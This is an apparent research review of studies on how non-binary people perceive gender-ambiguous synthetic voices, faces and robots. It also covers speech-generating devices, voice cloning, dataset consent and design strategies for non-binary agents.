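Here non-binary people prefer Sam, as in the survey, but trust it less than men and women do, as in the experiment. They also trust the conventional kind of voice less than men and women do, and less than they trust Sam.

Checking this would require non-binary listeners' ratings of ordinary male and female voices. The 2025 paper analyses only the six ambiguous voices, but De Cet's thesis mentions that participants also heard one masculine and one feminine voice as attention checks, to catch people who weren't listening. These two voices scored higher than most of the ambiguous ones for trust, comfort and appeal. De Cet concludes that listeners still tend to prefer clearly gendered voices, but this may not be true of the non-binary third of them. Splitting the scores by the listener's gender would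 be an easy way to find out, although with only one voice of each kind, either could be unusually good or bad.

The same limitation applies to Sam's last place, because two-thirds of the people whose responses were averaged were men and women. Non-binary listeners may have ranked Sam higher or lower than the others did. De Cet and colleagues tested whether the groups differed overall, but they don't report testing whether the groups ranked the voices differently.

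The choice of voice also explained far more of the variation in trust (about 21%) than participants' gender did (about 2%). If men and women gave identical ratings, that 2% corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.3 points between them and non-binary listeners. The gap between Sam and Fable was 1.6 points.

Much of that larger gap may have little to do with gender. Fable was the only voice with a British accent, and the participants lived in Britain. One man wrote that he liked "the British one" best, "maybe because I'm British?" Fable also sounded by far the most human, and another man was sure that one of the voices belonged to a real person. Across the six voices, average trust was strongly correlated with average human-likeness (r = 0.96, or 0.81 without Fable, calculated from the published averages). Six voices are too few to separate the effect of human-likeness from that of accent or anything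 else, but Sam's poor scores could be largely due to dated speech software.

The voices also differed in how ambiguous they were. In De Cet's earlier test, 180 listeners heard Sam as the most balanced between masculine and feminine. Fable and Blue, the two best-liked voices in the 2025 experiment, were not among the three that people consistently heard as ambiguous. They are therefore doubtful examples of ambiguity, while Sam, the best example, was also the least human-sounding.

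### Did the word "ambiguous" put non-binary listeners off?

Before listening, half of the participants in each group read that the voices were ambiguous and blended masculine and feminine characteristics, while the other half read only that they would hear six voices. De Cet and colleagues conclude that the explanation made non-binary listeners more critical. De Cet repeats this conclusion in her thesis and suggests that the word "ambiguous" may have implied that non-binary identities are vague.

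In De Cet and colleagues' study, the non-binary participants who had not read the explanation trusted the voices less than every other group did, including the non-binary participants who had read it. They also reported more aversion than the informed non-binary participants. De Cet and colleagues mention this higher aversion in their discussion, but immediately afterwards they write that the explanation tended to make non-binary participants like the voices less, which is the opposite of what these results suggest.

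Someone may have swapped the two conditions in the analysis or the write-up. Unless the mistake is in the analysis, the specific tests are more reliable than the summary, and the experiment doesn't support the idea that the label alienated people. If anything, the explanation helped. People who expected a blend of masculine and feminine may have attributed an odd-sounding voice to its design, while those without the explanation may have just thought the voice was bad.

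This also narrows the main finding, because the only significant differences in trust involved the 37 non-binary people who received no explanation. The 37 who received one did not differ significantly from men or women. De Cet later surveyed non-binary people about what to call such voices, a more direct way to study labels.

### Six ratings from each person

A second weakness is that De Cet and colleagues seem to have treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Their 222 participants each rated six voices, giving 1,332 ratings on each scale. Their tests list 1,321 residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting the statistical model. This is exactly the 1,332 ratings minus the 11 quantities needed for the effects they report.

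Six ratings from one listener contain less information about group differences than ratings from six listeners, because someone who dislikes one synthetic voice will often dislike the next. Ignoring this makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The F statistic measures how large a difference is compared with random variation, and a rough correction is:

corrected F = reported F / (1 + 5r)

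Here r is the correlation between one person's ratings of different voices, and 5 is the number of extra ratings per person. With 222 people in six groups, a difference between men, women and non-binary people is significant if F is at least about 3.0.

| Scale | Reported F for participants' gender | F if r = 0.3 | Significant as long as r is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 12.6 | 5.0 | 0.63 |
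| Aversion | 9.6 | 3.8 | 0.43 |
| Human-likeness | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.26 |

The published figures don't include r. If r were moderate, such as 0.3, the differences in trust and aversion would still hold, but the difference in human-likeness would not. Because each person heard all six voices, the error has the opposite effect on comparisons between voices, so the large differences between Fable, Sam and the rest still hold.

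De Cet and colleagues suggest that non-binary listeners may have given lower ratings because they didn't recognise themselves in the voices, had more at stake, or noticed masculine and feminine cues that others missed. The last reason fits Hope and Lilley's finding that gender-expansive listeners need more than a change of pitch before they hear a different gender. If so, non-binary people should object most to a voice such as Can_1, a woman's voice with the pitch lowered, and less to Sam. Comparing each group's ratings of each voice would test this.

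Participants' comments don't help much, because only two non-binary people left substantial ones and neither mentioned identity. One found some voices too slow and their pitch "off", and the other enjoyed the voices and wanted more accents.

### Lower ratings for every face

A study of faces included the comparison missing from the published analysis of voices. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed nine computer-generated faces to 359 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland (120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people). Three of the faces were masculine, three were feminine and three were neutral. The researchers told participants that the faces were prototypes for a virtual assistant.

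Participants rated how likeable and attractive each face was and how willing they were to interact with it. They also judged its agency (whether it could lead or make important decisions, for example) and its communion (whether it could show affection or compassion). Non-binary participants gave significantly lower ratings on all five measures:

| Measure | Men | Women | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
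| Agency (1–7) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Communion (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Willingness to interact (1–7) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Attractiveness (0–100) | 53 | 50 | 28 |

Non-binary people rated masculine, feminine and neutral faces about equally low, although Reina and colleagues had expected them to prefer the neutral ones. The gaps were also much wider than the gap of about 0.3 points for trust in the voice experiment.

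This makes the lower voice ratings look less like a response to ambiguity. If De Cet and colleagues' non-binary listeners were as reserved about synthetic voices as Reina and colleagues' participants were about synthetic faces, they would have rated any six synthetic voices lower, even obviously male and female ones. But people may respond differently to faces and voices, and the two studies sampled different people.

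It is less clear why non-binary participants disliked all the faces. Reina and colleagues emphasise attitudes to gender, which they measured after the face ratings with questions about sexism towards women and prejudice towards men. Non-binary people scored far lower than the others on most of these measures, averaging 1.1 for hostile sexism, compared with 2.8 for both men and women. Once the researchers took these scores into account, the groups no longer differed significantly on agency, communion or likeability, but they still differed on willingness to interact and on attractiveness.

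The researchers suggest that non-binary participants were rejecting gender stereotypes. That's an odd explanation for calling a face unattractive, and the statistics don't establish it. The groups' attitudes differed so much that the analysis can't easily separate the effect of those attitudes from the effect of being non-binary. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which would raise both their prejudice scores and their face ratings. Reina and colleagues raise this possibility themselves for one of the prejudice scales.

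Participants might also have realised that the study was about gender and reacted against it, but the gap was already there for the first face each person saw, before they could compare masculine, feminine and neutral ones.

General distrust of AI could also explain the lower ratings. The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI* reports a study in which trans participants held more negative opinions of AI than cisgender people did. It quotes Haimson, who expects people outside the usual categories to distrust a technology "that's forcing everything into boxes". Such distrust would lower a person's ratings of every voice and face without changing which one they prefer, so it fits the survey of Sam too. But the study of attitudes to AI also found that women trusted AI less than men did, and this explanation fits less well with that finding because women and men gave similar ratings in both experiments.

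Reina and colleagues also propose that non-binary people may have wanted to see more gender in the faces. The researchers had cropped each face at the forehead and left out hair, clothes and make-up. For many non-binary people, gender is a combination of masculine and feminine features rather than an absence of both, and a bare face shows neither. The researchers therefore recommend expressive avatars that users can customise. The idea is reasonable, but they didn't test such avatars. They also write that neutrality may be detrimental, although the neutral faces did no worse than the masculine and feminine ones.

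Non-binary participants may not have seen the "neutral" faces as neutral, either. Thirty people in an earlier study judged how masculine, feminine and neutral the nine faces looked, but the 2026 participants did not. Reina and colleagues cite research by Atwood and colleagues in which trans, non-binary and genderqueer people classified androgynous faces more accurately than cisgender people did.

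### What trans and non-binary users ask for

For *Speaking from Experience*, Rincón, Keyes and Cath (2021) interviewed 15 trans and non-binary users of voice assistants, recruited through LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers find conventional voice AI overlooks trans and nonbinary users*, 13 were negative about how well the assistants' voices represented them, and 11 said that the assistants were not designed for people like them.

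Participants did not want companies to create a single fixed voice for trans or non-binary people, because they thought it would erase the differences between them and reinforce the idea that each gender has its own vocal range. Some proposed a wide choice of "ungendered" voices instead. The survey of Sam could not have captured this view well, because someone who wanted many voices could only choose the closest one on offer or express no preference.

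The researchers made a similar complaint about Q, the "genderless" voice from 2019. They argued that its makers treated trans voices as one uniform group and non-binary voices as a third gender option. The makers produced a single voice from recordings of multiple speakers. The researchers counted six speakers, while the makers said there were about two dozen.

Many of the participants' concerns were about privacy, their safety around devices that are always listening, and the motives of the companies that sell them, rather than how an assistant sounds. A voice can reveal that someone is trans, which can lead to harassment or violence. VentureBeat cites a 2015 survey in which 46% of transgender people had experienced verbal harassment. Several participants had mixed feelings even about an assistant with a trans voice and gender-affirming features, partly because of privacy and partly because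 they doubted developers would keep their promises.

Rincón and colleagues concluded that assistants should, at a minimum:

- protect trans users' privacy in ways designed with them
- include features for purposes specific to trans people
- represent and affirm users' genders

They wanted trans people to help develop all of this. They also urged researchers to build assistants outside large companies, with trans communities in charge.

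Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and they took place before most of today's voices were available. Software that generates a voice from a written description has since made it much easier to offer a wide choice, but it doesn't address privacy, which remains a concern. In *Queer Perspectives on Equitable Robotics for Wellbeing*, Korpan, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that robots can lose queer people's trust by inferring their identity without asking or by simulating empathy, even when the robots work as intended. They recommend that robots have limited roles, collect little data, explain what they do and leave users in control. By that standard, an assistant should not infer from a user's speech that they are probably non-binary and switch to a non-binary voice, however good that voice is.

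### Robots without a gender

Trans and non-binary people were more welcoming when Stolp-Smith and Williams (2024) asked them about robots, in what the researchers describe as the first study of these groups' views on robot design. Participants readily accepted robots depicted as agender (having no gender) and thought they could help make people who aren't cisgender seem more normal to others. Reina and colleagues, summarising the study, add that many participants saw robots as a chance to subvert gender norms. Choice of pronouns and inclusive language mattered to them.

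This could be consistent with the low ratings for neutral faces. Stolp-Smith and Williams asked about a design strategy, and people can support a strategy while disliking a particular example of it. Presenting a robot as agender also makes an open statement about gender, whereas Reina and colleagues showed neutral faces without names, pronouns or explanation. Nobody seems to have tested whether this openness matters by showing non-binary people the same neutral agent with and without such a statement.

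Participants were supportive but warned of backlash, caricature and dehumanisation. Trans and non-binary people could face the backlash, even though they had no say in the product. A designer could turn a few stereotypes about non-binary people into a robot's personality. And if the only agender characters most people ever meet are machines, they may come to think of agender people as less than human. Stolp-Smith and Williams found that political and economic conditions affect all these risks, so the same robot could be welcome in one country and cause trouble for agender people in another.

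## What do non-binary people who speak through a device need?

A speech-generating device speaks aloud what a person types or selects as symbols or pictures, for people who cannot rely on their own speech. It may be a dedicated machine or an app on a tablet. People use one because of cerebral palsy, autism, a stroke or many other conditions. Some people use it all day and some only when they are too tired to talk.

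A speech device's voice represents its user in every conversation, while an assistant's voice belongs to a product, and people who dislike it can ignore it. If the device sounds like a man, strangers will probably take the user for a man. Friends also come to know the user by that voice. Weinberg, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, interviewed an Argentine man who had spoken for years through a Mexican voice called Rodrigo. When he sent friends clips of an Argentine voice, closer to how he hears himself, they replied "that's not you".

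The user may not control the voice. Weinberg, who has spoken through a device for over 13 years, spent months refining an Argentine voice with ElevenLabs' software. Then the company updated its model, and the voice began changing accent mid-sentence.

### Eight people in a survey of 53

In the same project, Weinberg and colleagues surveyed device users online. They received 692 responses, but many came from people outside the community or looked AI-generated. To screen these out, the team planted fake organisation names among the answers and asked the remaining respondents for proof, such as a photograph of their device. That left 53 people, eight of them non-binary.

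The non-binary respondents rated nearly all of the survey's eleven measures about one point lower than men and women did, on scales from 1 to 5. Their satisfaction averaged 2.62, against 3.56 for the other 45 people, and they rated other people's reactions to their voice at 2.88, against 3.93. Most of the differences were statistically significant. Ratings for ease of personalising the voice were low overall, averaging 2.7, and did not differ significantly by gender.

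With only eight participants, if two had given satisfaction scores two points higher, the average would have been 3.1 and more than half the gap would have disappeared. The eleven measures are not independent evidence either, since someone who is fed up with their voice will tend to rate most of them low. The researchers did not ask about diagnoses, and they decline to generalise from the results.

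One respondent wrote that the voices on offer were very feminine, very masculine or children's. Another used a child's voice as the closest option to a neutral one and said that people "give me a hard time" about it. A third wanted voices that would "confuse people about my gender" and didn't much care whether they sounded human.

The one non-binary person among the six interviewees gave ElevenLabs' software a written description of a gender-neutral speaker, but kept getting gendered voices. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that the software had no model of a non-binary voice. That may be right, but the description also asked for a Boston accent, Mandarin with a slight Beijing accent, and correct Hebrew and Yiddish, and the software got much of that wrong too. Asking only for a gender-neutral voice would have been a cleaner test.

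### Voices that feel like one's own

Hope and Székely (2025), in *Voices of 'cyborg awesomeness'*, asked 12 non-binary device users to listen to seven synthetic samples and imagine speaking with each. Most of the samples came from adjustable voices they had built a year earlier from gender-expansive speakers, or from other software they had trained on those speakers. Participants said whether each voice affirmed their gender, what they felt in their bodies, and whether they would want to control that feature of the voice on their own device.

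| Sample | Average pitch (Hz) | Estimated vocal tract (cm) | Affirmed gender (of 12) | Wanted the control (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathy | 203 | 14.6 | 1 at most | 9 |
| Tense | 127 | 15.3 | 7 | 11 |
| Very short vocal tract | 193 | 12.6 | 3 | 12 |
| Very long vocal tract | 99 | 16.3 | 5 | 12 |
| Blend, mostly speaker one | 194 | 14.2 | 0 | 12 |
| Blend, mostly speaker two | 123 | 14.6 | 9 | 12 |
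| Changes speaker mid-sentence | 169 | 14.4 to 16.7 | 6 | 9 |

Some participants immediately recognised a voice as their own. One wrote of the second blend, "It was my voice", and said they had never found another so close to their own speech. Others felt just as strongly that a voice was not theirs, and one called their reaction to the breathy sample "visceral". Half the participants liked the sample that shifted gradually from one speaker to another over seven and a half seconds, but one of the others said it "started at a Nope Not Me and ended at a different Nope Not Me".

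Pitch may explain more of these results than the features the samples were meant to demonstrate. The three samples above 190 Hz suited almost nobody, while the three below 130 Hz did much better. People who rejected the breathy voice may have been rejecting its pitch, and the study can't separate breathiness from pitch.

The favourite voice, at 123 Hz, is also well below the pitch range shared by men and women, which designers of ambiguous voices usually aim for. Its pitch is typical of a man's, but its estimated vocal tract was as short as the breathy sample's, and one participant heard it as "femme on balance". These twelve participants clearly did not need a voice to have a middling pitch, though twelve people are too few to establish what non-binary device users prefer.

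Not all participants wanted to sound human. The voice with the long vocal tract was well beyond anything the original speaker would produce, and one participant loved it because it was "not trying to be human". Another said they didn't particularly identify with being human. Researchers who score synthetic voices on human-likeness would mark this voice down for not sounding human.

The last column of the table may be the most useful for designers. Nine people wanted to control breathiness, although the breathy sample suited at most one of them, so a setting can be worth including even when one example of it suits almost nobody.

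### Living with a new voice

Using a voice on one's device for a task such as ordering groceries is a harder test than imagining it there. *Creation, Perception, and Use of Gender Expansive Synthetic Voices* (Hope, 2024) had already tested a voice in use with one non-binary person, called TT.

Hope recorded 16 gender-expansive Americans and built four synthetic voices from them. One voice used all 16 speakers, and the other three used the eight non-binary, four transfeminine and four transmasculine speakers respectively. Listeners heard the transfeminine voice as highly masculine and the transmasculine one as more ambiguous. The speakers' gender was therefore a poor guide to how a synthetic voice sounded, at least with only four speakers in a group.

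TT wanted an androgynous pitch and a mixture of masculine and feminine features. Hope made more voices by combining the intonation and rhythm of one group with the sound of another, much as Sam's makers had done. TT rated eight voices from 0 to 100 for how well they affirmed their gender. The highest-rated voice combined the non-binary speakers' intonation with the transmasculine speakers' sound and scored 80, while the next best scored 62.

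TT put the top three voices on their device and wrote eight journal entries about using them in February 2023. On the days they mainly used the winning voice, they rated it 6.75 out of 10 for affirming their gender. They wrote that it made them neither male nor female: "it is just, neither". Its average pitch was about 159 Hz, so TT wanted the middling pitch that the 2025 participants did without.

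Other people had more trouble with the voice. TT's partner could not follow it over even slight background noise and grew frustrated. When TT went to collect a farm-produce order, the people there were confused. TT took this as a sign that the voice worked, since it meant nobody could place it as male or female, but also found it dehumanising when people didn't know how to deal with them. Hope built the voices with software from 2017. Current software would probably make them clearer, but it would not make strangers less confused.

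### Voice sovereignty

*Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* describes the same trade-off between being understood and sounding like oneself. One participant had picked their device's voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". Another used a male voice with the pitch lowered, which their app had not allowed for a long time.

These users lack what the paper calls "voice sovereignty", the "recognized authority to define, control, and enact one's voice". The paper borrows the idea of sovereignty from Indigenous thought. Recognition matters because a person can have every setting they want and still go unheard if others won't wait for them to finish typing.

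Three non-binary device users answered eight open questions about their daily lives and their voices, thought about them for a week, and answered them again. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes:

- **Daily life.** Participants kept their devices close, and one sometimes took theirs along mostly for comfort. Noise, water, fatigue and impatient people made the devices harder to use.
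- **Identity.** They wanted more gender-neutral and queer voices, and also regional ones, such as an Appalachian accent or a gender-neutral New England voice.
- **Power and agency.** They wanted to switch between several voices from moment to moment, and one wanted a voice that was deliberately uncanny. Feeling unsafe sometimes made it harder for one of them to speak at all.

Three people are too few to show how common any of this is. As the researchers acknowledge, the questions also asked directly about identity and limitations, so it is no surprise that the answers were about them. Much of the first theme would apply to device users of any gender.

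Based on these answers, the researchers want device users to help design voices and to join research teams as equals. They also suggest training conversation partners to wait and having the device show when its user is composing a message. These last two changes don't require a new voice, and they might help more people than a new voice would. The researchers add that control over authorship will matter more as devices start using language models to complete people's sentences.

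More control can also be a burden. Before building their adjustable voices, Székely and Hope surveyed ten non-binary device users. Nine wanted a wider range of genders, and eight wanted voices without male or female labels. Three users then tried the finished system. One, who was hard of hearing, found the number of choices overwhelming. Another said they could happily spend weeks perfecting a voice. The third liked the unlabelled controls but thought some people would need simple labels, even slightly gendered ones. A device could probably satisfy all three by offering a short list of ready-made voices, with the detailed controls available for those who want them.

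### Copying a voice from a few seconds of audio

Personalising a device's voice used to require long recording sessions. One non-binary respondent to Weinberg and colleagues' survey tried Apple's Personal Voice and found the recordings difficult to complete. The respondent, who is Australian, thought the resulting voice sounded "very American" and never used it.

Zero-shot voice cloning removes most of that work. The software computes a speaker embedding from a few seconds of someone's speech and uses it to read out any text in that voice. It still needs a voice to copy. Many device users cannot supply their own, and some would not want to, but they could use a willing donor's voice instead.

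Whether this works for non-binary users depends on how well the software copies voices unlike those it learned from. Francis and colleagues, whose listeners gave mixed verdicts on six systems, also checked whether automatic scores, which developers often use in place of listeners, gave the same answers. One kind of score compares the embedding of the original recording (a) with that of the copy (b):

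similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A result of 1 means that the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The researchers calculated this with three different speaker-recognition models.

| System | Listeners: gender-expansive voices (0–100) | Listeners: other voices (0–100) | Automatic similarity for gender-expansive voices, compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 75 | 68 | Higher on two models, no difference on one |
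| E2-TTS | 72 | 65 | Higher on all three |
| CosyVoice2 | 63 | 56 | Higher on two, no difference on one |
| Zonos | 47 | 50 (not significant) | One higher, one lower, one no difference |
| XTTS | 43 | 55 | Slightly higher on one, no difference on two |
| LinaSpeech | 40 | 59 | Lower on all three |

The automatic scores do not share a consistent bias. A developer who relied on them would have caught LinaSpeech's failure but missed XTTS's, where listeners heard a clear problem that none of the three models detected. Part of the disagreement may be due to the samples, since the software scored copies of all 28 speakers and the listeners rated copies of only eight.

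Francis and colleagues also ran two programs that predict how people would rate the quality of a recording. One scored the gender-expansive copies lower for all six systems, though by no more than about 0.1 points out of 5. The other showed no difference for four systems and scored the gender-expansive copies slightly higher for two. At least one program must be misleading, but the study can't show which, because its listeners rated similarity, not quality.

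The researchers suspect that training material matters. XTTS and LinaSpeech learned from people reading aloud, while F5-TTS and E2-TTS learned from spontaneous speech, which probably includes a wider range of speakers. This is only a guess, because the four systems differ in many other ways, but it fits one result. Hope and Székely made their blended voices with a version of XTTS further trained on 14 gender-expansive speakers, and their participants liked one of those blends best.

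An earlier study, *Just Because We Camp, Doesn't Mean We Should* (Sigurgeirsson and Ungless, 2024), used XTTS to copy the voices of men whom LGBTQ+ listeners heard as sounding gay, and of a comparison group who did not sound gay. The copies made the two groups sound more alike. On a scale from 1 (definitely sounds straight) to 7 (definitely sounds gay), the first group's rating fell from 5.3 to 4.7 and the second's rose from 2.6 to 3.3. The study was about sexuality, not gender, but a device user whose voice drifts towards the average in this way loses something listeners can hear.

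### Consent and misuse

The obvious remedy is to record more gender-expansive people. In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six general English speech datasets and found that queer speakers made up between 0% and 1.4% of each. Common Voice, the largest, has almost 95,000 speakers, none of them labelled transgender or non-binary, though some may well be without saying so. Identifying oneself in a public dataset carries risks, so a small project that these speakers trust may reach them better than an open invitation to everyone.

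A voice is hard to anonymise. Sigurgeirsson and Ungless warn that a labelled recording could out someone whose voice others recognise, which in some countries could be fatal. People could also use synthetic queer voices for mockery, or train software to detect queer and transgender people by ear. Sigurgeirsson and Ungless therefore advise against publishing labelled queer voice data or adding queer voices to speech software for the general public. A blanket refusal to provide such voices would most harm people who speak through a device, because they need them more than anyone.

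Existing collections handle the risk differently. Hope releases the MAGES corpus, the source of the 14 speakers above, only after a meeting about the intended use. Anyone can download a collection of 20 masculine voices, some from transgender or non-binary speakers, but its creators intend it for clinical use, such as voice coaching, and not for training AI. *Queer Waves* (Siegert, Marquenie and Grawunder, 2025) compiles German speech from podcasts and YouTube videos by people who identify themselves as LGBTQIA+. Those speakers chose to be public about their identity, but that doesn't mean they agreed to have their voices used to train software.

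Controlled access protects the recordings better than the voices made from them. When a device plays a donor's voice aloud, a bystander can record a few seconds and clone the voice. Blending two donors' voices might make each donor harder to recognise, but Hope and Székely did not test this.

Donors should be able to change their minds, but withdrawal is harder still to handle because someone else may have spoken with the donated voice for years, and deleting it would take away the voice that person's friends know. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* lists consent procedures among the things that developers of these devices have yet to work out.

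## Should designers aim for neutral, ambiguous or openly non-binary agents?

Designers who want to move beyond male and female agents have five main strategies, and these have different purposes:

| Strategy | What the designer does | What it is for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cues | Avoids gendered names, wording, looks and tasks | Giving people less reason to gender the agent | People may assume "male" when they find no cues |
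| Mixing cues | Combines, say, a feminine voice with a masculine body | Making the agent hard to place, or showing gender as a mixture | People may decide by the agent's job instead |
| Representing an identity | Presents the agent as non-binary, agender or queer | Recognition for people with that identity | One product can turn a varied group into a caricature |
| User choice | Offers several voices, looks or pronouns | Letting each person decide | Many people keep the default |
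| Sounding less human | Uses an openly mechanical voice or body | Making human gender seem irrelevant | People may trust the agent less |

An openly non-binary persona is of no use to a bank that wants callers to think about their overdraft rather than the assistant's gender. A game studio writing a non-binary character gains little from removing gender cues, since players might never notice that the character is non-binary. User choice can be combined with any of the other strategies, but an agent can't both announce a gender and hide it.

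### Can a voice be genderless?

Sutton (2020), in *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, worried about a coincidence. Q, the "genderless" voice, and UNESCO's report on sexism in voice assistants both appeared in 2019, so people might conclude that Q was the solution and that an assistant with a genderless voice can't be sexist. Sutton's argument against this has four steps:

1. Listeners assign gender to a voice. The voice doesn't contain it.
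2. People construct gender from many other things too, so the voice is only one part of an assistant that can suggest one.
3. A genderless voice is therefore redundant if something else in the design leads people to gender the assistant.
4. Designers should call such voices "gender-ambiguous", and should examine everything in the design that might suggest a gender.

Good evidence supports the second step. In *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender*, for example, a portrait made Siri's Quinn voice sound more female.

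Sutton's argument shows only that a genderless voice is not enough, not that such a voice is impossible. If listeners assign gender, they could also decline to assign it. To rule that out, Sutton would have to add that people always gender an agent. In their review of ambiguous voices, De Cet and colleagues attribute a weaker claim to Sutton, that people tend to assign gender whenever an agent has human-like traits.

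Under that version, designers could still avoid gendering an agent by removing its human-like traits. The picture study by Seaborn and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Most people who saw Cody, the industrial robot, declined to place it on a scale from masculine to feminine. Most of those who declined gave it a "robotic" gender instead of none, which weakens the result as a counterexample to Sutton. So the mechanical look kept most people from giving the robot a human gender, but most of the rest saw it as male.

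In a 2021 experiment by Steinhaeusser and colleagues, which Reina and colleagues summarise, the small robot NAO told a story in a male, female or neutral voice. The voice made no significant difference to people's attitudes towards the robot or to how absorbed they were in the story. Steinhaeusser and colleagues suggest that NAO looked too unlike a human for people to form gendered expectations. That may be so, but people can also notice a voice's gender without it affecting their attitudes.

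An openly mechanical voice would still use human language, have a name and do a job. So Sutton's advice to check the whole design holds even if the claim that no voice can be genderless is too strong.

Sounding mechanical has costs as well. Listeners in the 2025 experiment with six ambiguous voices trusted the less human-sounding ones less. That matters little for a vacuum cleaner that announces a full dust bag, and a great deal for an assistant that explains a prescription. For a character meant to represent non-binary people, a mechanical voice is probably the worst choice, because it links being non-binary with not being human. (Some non-binary people who speak through a device want to sound that way, but they are choosing it for themselves.)

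### What eighteen non-binary people called four voices

In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous*, De Cet and colleagues asked 18 non-binary speakers of American English to label four synthetic voices in their own words. Hope had built the voices from recordings of gender-expansive people, but the survey did not include this information.

The 18 participants gave 72 labels, and 39 included gender-expansive language. The most common were "nonbinary" (nine times), "any gender" (seven) and descriptions of a mix of masculine and feminine qualities (five). Only two participants used "male" or "female" labels for all four voices. Some answers combined several ideas. One person heard a man in his early twenties who was "potentially nonbinary/genderfluid". Another heard a slightly feminine voice and imagined a non-binary speaker who used "he" but was also fine with "they".

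De Cet and colleagues surveyed how people described voices like these. The results don't quite support their conclusion that non-binary listeners often prefer the labels "nonbinary" and "any gender", because someone can describe a voice as non-binary without wanting a company to print that word in a menu. Almost half the labels contained no gender-expansive language. The survey also had no ordinary male or female voice for comparison. A participant who could imagine "anyone" with one of these voices might have said the same about any voice, since a non-binary person can sound like anything.

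The researchers recommend different words for different purposes:

- **Queer** suits a voice that represents queer identities, experiences or politics and openly refuses the gender binary, such as the voice of a queer avatar.
- **Nonbinary** or **any gender** suits a voice closely tied to the lives of non-binary and other gender-expansive people.
- **Ambiguous** suits a voice meant to reduce gendering without representing anyone, for instance in an experiment where gender would get in the way.

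They have a reservation about "ambiguous" too. The prefix *ambi-* means "both", which suggests that there are two genders to be unsure between.

The case for "queer" rests more on theory than on the survey, where it was not among the three most common descriptions. De Cet and colleagues draw on Butler, who valued the word because it resists a stable definition. It was also a slur for much of the twentieth century. A queer community group can use it for its own assistant with little risk of misunderstanding, but a phone company that offers a "Queer voice" in a hundred countries can't assume every user knows that people have reclaimed the word.

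The musicologist Freya Jarman-Ivens, whom De Cet and colleagues cite, warns that naming something fluid can fix it in place. A company could avoid this by giving voices numbers or invented names and letting people listen, as Apple did with Voice 5. But a name like "Voice 5" doesn't offer recognition to non-binary people who are looking for it.

### Wording, appearance and movement

For languages with grammatical gender, the same paper recommends rephrasing to designers who want to reduce gendering. For example, a Spanish-speaking assistant can say it is ready with *ya estoy*, roughly "here I am", instead of the usual *estoy listo* (masculine) or *estoy lista* (feminine).

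De Cet and colleagues also advise against nurturing phrases such as "Don't worry, I'll help" and commanding ones such as "Proceed to the next step". Their neutral alternative describes the outcome: "The process is complete. Please proceed by uploading the document." The second sentence of this example is still an instruction, so the distinction between neutral and commanding is less clear than the advice implies. In the 2026 chatbot experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, people took short, direct replies as a sign of masculinity, so an assistant with no warmth could sound like a man rather than neutral. Only testing with users would show whether it does.

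For robots and on-screen characters, the advice is to avoid:

- exaggerated sexual characteristics, and body shapes, clothes or facial features that suggest a man or a woman
- gestures and postures that people associate with one gender, including how much space the agent takes up
- tasks and behaviour that reinforce gendered expectations, such as caring or commanding roles

The last item is the hardest to follow, because the task is often the reason for building the robot. A hospital that needs a care robot can't give it another job to keep its gender unclear, so it can only avoid adding other gender cues, such as a soft voice or a pink apron.

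The advice for openly queer or non-binary agents is nearly the opposite. Here designers should try combinations, such as a feminine or mid-pitched voice with a more masculine body. Mixing doesn't necessarily make a robot unpleasant, since Quori, the humanoid in Dennler and colleagues' experiments, got similar ratings whether or not its voice matched its clothes. But a mixture could look like a mistake, so De Cet and colleagues want community members to help decide what a queer agent looks and sounds like. Where possible, users should also be able to choose their own combinations.

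### Three ideas for queer robots

Axelsson (2025), in *Speculative Design of Equitable Robotics*, takes the idea of openly queer agents further. The essay points out that fictional robots are often queer "by default", in that they have no gender and no sexuality, but that their creators rarely treat this as an identity. It then imagines three uses for queer robots:

1. A robot with a queer identity could keep company with queer people, especially young ones who are beginning to explore who they are. It could introduce them to queer culture and build their self-esteem.
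2. A robot could talk to straight and cisgender people who know few queer people but are willing to question their assumptions. Queer people would then no longer have to act as patient educators.
3. Queer people could own a network of robots that passes on information about, for example, community meet-ups, gender transition and sexual health. These robots would not need a queer identity themselves.

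Axelsson offers these as starting points for discussion and did not build or test any of them. A related experiment gives some reason to doubt that the robot educator would work. Reina and colleagues describe a study by Galatolo and colleagues in which 400 people watched humanoid robots challenge gender stereotypes. Participants, particularly men, found female-looking robots less credible when the robots spoke up about women's under-representation in science and technology. If audiences discount a robot that seems to speak for its own group, an openly queer robot could also struggle to persuade its intended audience, though nobody has tested this.

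The network seems the most promising of the three, because it offers a service and doesn't depend on anyone accepting that a machine can be queer. Its main risk is to privacy. A record of who asked about gender transition would be dangerous if someone hostile obtained it. For reasons like this, Korpan and colleagues recommend that robots for queer people collect as little data as possible.

### Servants and selling points

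UNESCO objected that female assistants teach people to expect obedience from women. If that is right, an obedient non-binary assistant could teach people to expect obedience from non-binary people, who are a smaller group with less power to object. Many users know no non-binary people, so the assistant they give orders to might be the only non-binary character they interact with.

Making an agent openly non-binary does not seem to protect it from poor treatment. In a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, people exploited partners labelled non-binary about as often as partners labelled female. Nobody has measured whether people carry this habit over from non-binary or female agents to human beings.

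The best reply to this objection is to give the non-binary agent a different role, such as a teacher, a museum guide or a character with opinions who refuses abuse. De Cet and colleagues suggest queer voices for inclusive education and gender-diverse health services, where the agent has knowledge to share and its identity has a purpose. The objection is weaker against a merely ambiguous voice, because it doesn't present itself as a member of any group. This is a reason not to call an ordinary household assistant "non-binary" just because its pitch is between typical male and female pitch.

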